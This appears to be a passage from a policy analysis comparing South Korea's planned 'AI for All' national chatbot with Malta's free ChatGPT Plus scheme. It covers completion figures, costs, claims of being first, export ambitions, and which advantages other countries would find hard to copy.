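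Malta has about 575,000 people, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving everyone in this country free access to ChatGPT Plus*, so a little under 6% of the population had completed the course after roughly five and a half months. The same share of South Korea's population would be about 2.8 million people, far below the programme's goal of 10 million monthly users. Completions in Malta also slowed. It took seven weeks for the first 16,000 people to finish and about 17 more for the next 16,000.

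These numbers show that offering a famous product for free isn't enough to reach most of a population within half a year. They don't show that AI for All will struggle, because completing a two-hour course takes more commitment than opening a chatbot in KakaoTalk, and some Maltese who already had a subscription may have seen no reason to apply. The course may still be worthwhile if people use the tools more safely afterwards, but completion figures don't measure that.

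Malta gave people a leading model immediately without building a service, but it depends on foreign companies. The first subscriptions should run out around May 2027, and people will then have to pay, return to a free version or hope that the government renews the offer. South Korea has at least promised to keep its service's essential functions free for longer.

The cost of Malta's approach is unknown. Economy minister Silvio Schembri refused to publish the agreement with OpenAI, saying it contained commercially sensitive information, but offered to show it confidentially to the opposition legislator who had asked for it. At the usual price of $20 a month, 32,000 one-year ChatGPT Plus subscriptions would cost about $7.7 million, but Malta may have negotiated a much lower price, and some people chose Microsoft instead of ChatGPT. South Korea has published a breakdown of its planned spending,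 so other governments can estimate what its approach would cost them.

The United Arab Emirates should not be on the list of countries that have bought ChatGPT for everyone. Reports in 2025 that all residents would receive ChatGPT Plus cited no direct source (Khaleej Times, 2025). The story appears to come from an OpenAI announcement that the country would be the first "to enable ChatGPT nationwide", which doesn't promise anyone a paid plan for free. Benzinga's *Fact-Check* also rejected the claim, explaining that the partnership was about using ChatGPT in areas such as education, healthcare and government services.

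### Whether South Korea is first

PYMNTS's *South Korea Turns AI Into a Public Utility* (2026) calls South Korea the first country to offer AI as a public utility. The Next Web claims more narrowly that it would be the first G20 nation to offer AI to its whole population as a public service. Haggard writes that no other country has attempted anything close.

Malta's scheme disproves the broadest version of the claim, because Malta announced free access to a paid AI service for all its adults and teenagers two months before South Korea opened its call for bids. Thousands of people had received subscriptions by July. Malta and OpenAI also called the scheme a world first. Whether it is a "public utility" depends partly on how the term is defined, since the government distributes a private product for a year instead of providing a lasting service.

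From 15 December, South Korea will apparently be the first country to fund its own general AI service for everyone, built mainly on domestic models and without a compulsory course or a one-year limit. It will also operate on a much larger scale than Malta, which has only about 1% of South Korea's population.

The Next Web wrote that South Korea would be the first G20 country to offer a general chatbot to its whole population, and the comparison with other countries supports this. Malta and Singapore aren't G20 members, Britain's chatbot covers government information, and none of the American, Chinese or Indian policies that 장 describes offers such a service. The claim remains conditional until South Korea's services open.

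### Interest from foreign governments

No foreign government appears to have announced that it is copying AI for All, and no foreign official appears to have publicly cited it as a model. Interest so far has come from journalists, company executives and a think tank with Korean ties.

Foreign officials follow South Korea's broader technology policy. In March 2026, four months before the call for AI for All, a research centre at the Japan Science and Technology Agency, a state body, published *韓国李政権の科学技術政策*. The study covers the Lee government's science and technology policy, including its priorities, institutions and research budget. It is evidence that Japan studies Korean policy, but it does not show that Japan plans a similar chatbot.

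It is too early to conclude much from the lack of imitators. A careful government would want figures on costs, errors and continued use before copying a national service, and South Korea can't supply them before the launch. Kairinos's statement that "other governments will be watching" is still a forecast.

Lee has been more active in offering South Korea as an example. At the G7 summit in June, he called for all countries to share in the gains from AI, according to *President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump* (2026) on the government's news site. In San Francisco the following month, he said South Korea would show the world how to bring AI into industry and daily life, Haggard reports. At a summit in Manila on 16 November, he proposed closer AI cooperation to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (*President proposes AI partnership, content initiatives to ASEAN*,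 2026). It is unclear from these invitations whether anyone wants this particular programme.

### South Korea's export hopes

The government wants other countries to buy Korean AI as well as admire the programme. On 1 December, while discussing AI for All with his cabinet, Lee said he hoped to export a "full stack" of Korean AI, 최 reported. A full stack includes everything from the processors to the services people use. A day earlier he had promised to help the software industry turn technology into products and expand abroad, according to 손 (2026), in *李대통령 "인공지능 역량, 곧 국가 경쟁력...기술 투자 확대"*.

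The science ministry's plan, called the K-AI semiconductor full package, connects support for AI chips, foundation models, cloud infrastructure, operating platforms and services. It aims to make Korean AI more competitive in world markets, according to KDI's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026). *Why South Korea pursues independent AI models* (Yoo, 2026) reports that in February officials were also looking to the United Arab Emirates as a partner that could help create wider demand for Korean models.

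AI for All could give Korean companies a large customer to cite when they sell abroad. Foreign buyers will have more confidence in a model that has handled millions of questions a day, and in a Korean AI chip that has run it reliably. Operators will also learn how to combine several models and keep them working at busy times, which is useful in any country.

The features that distinguish AI for All at home won't sell well abroad. Foreign customers have no use for a connection to Government24, and a model's fluency in Korean matters little to Arabic speakers. Without these advantages, Korean models have to compete with American and Chinese ones on quality and price. 장 reports that people in the industry think the companies still have to prove that state-supported use will lead to profits and overseas growth.

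South Korea's sales pitch is also contradictory, because a buyer who accepts its case against relying on foreign AI has a reason not to rely on Korean AI either. Korean companies could address this by letting customers modify the models and run them on their own machines, so that nobody in South Korea could switch them off. That would be a much better offer than access to a Korean chatbot, though it would probably bring in less recurring revenue.

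South Korea would also face competition from OpenAI, which already has a programme for national governments, with partnerships in Malta, Estonia and Greece. OpenAI also has an agreement with the United Arab Emirates, the partner South Korea hoped would help it find customers.

### What may be hard to copy

South Korea started with several advantages that many countries lack, most obviously a group of domestic companies with usable language models. The rules require each operator to use models from more than one of these companies, which would be impossible in a country with one developer or none.

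A country without domestic models could run openly released ones on local servers. It would still depend on others for new versions, but a foreign company couldn't suddenly shut down the service. The country could also achieve the purpose of the Korean 30% rule by requiring operators to be able to switch between at least two suppliers. Buying subscriptions, as Malta did, is simpler but gives the government less control.

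South Korea also has an advantage in funding for model development. The Next Web reports that the country is funding its AI ambitions with extra tax revenue from Samsung and SK Hynix during the chip boom. Few countries have such a windfall. Running a chatbot is cheap compared with developing models, so a government that doesn't build its own models can avoid the largest expense.

Language affects this choice too. A Korean company can reasonably hope to serve Korean speakers better than an American one does, and South Korea has enough people and money to make the attempt worthwhile. Britain has less to gain because the leading American models already work very well in English. Malta might benefit from a model designed for Maltese, but with half a million people it would struggle to recover the cost.

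South Korea also has KakaoTalk, a messaging app that almost everyone uses and that a Korean company owns. In many countries the nearest equivalent is WhatsApp, which belongs to the American company Meta. A government there would need Meta's cooperation and would compete with Meta's own AI inside the same app. A telephone service like SK Telecom's would be easier to copy.

Linked digital government takes longer to build, and even South Korea, with Government24 and widely used identity checks, has only partly built it. If a country's local offices keep separate records or accept only paper, a chatbot can explain a form but can't file it. That country would gain more by fixing its records first, because that would help everyone, including people who never use AI.

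The last advantage is **large telecom and platform companies that are willing to invest**. Most countries have big phone companies, but few develop language models or have a reason to subsidise a national chatbot. A government with only one suitable company also can't create the competition between operators that Lee wants, or replace a weak operator with another.

These advantages matter most for the general chatbot and the industrial policy behind it. A government could build the service Schwartz recommends with far fewer of them. It could start with accurate answers from official information, add a phone line, and then let the AI complete one common application before attempting the next. Many governments could do this with a rented model, without waiting for South Korea's programme to succeed.
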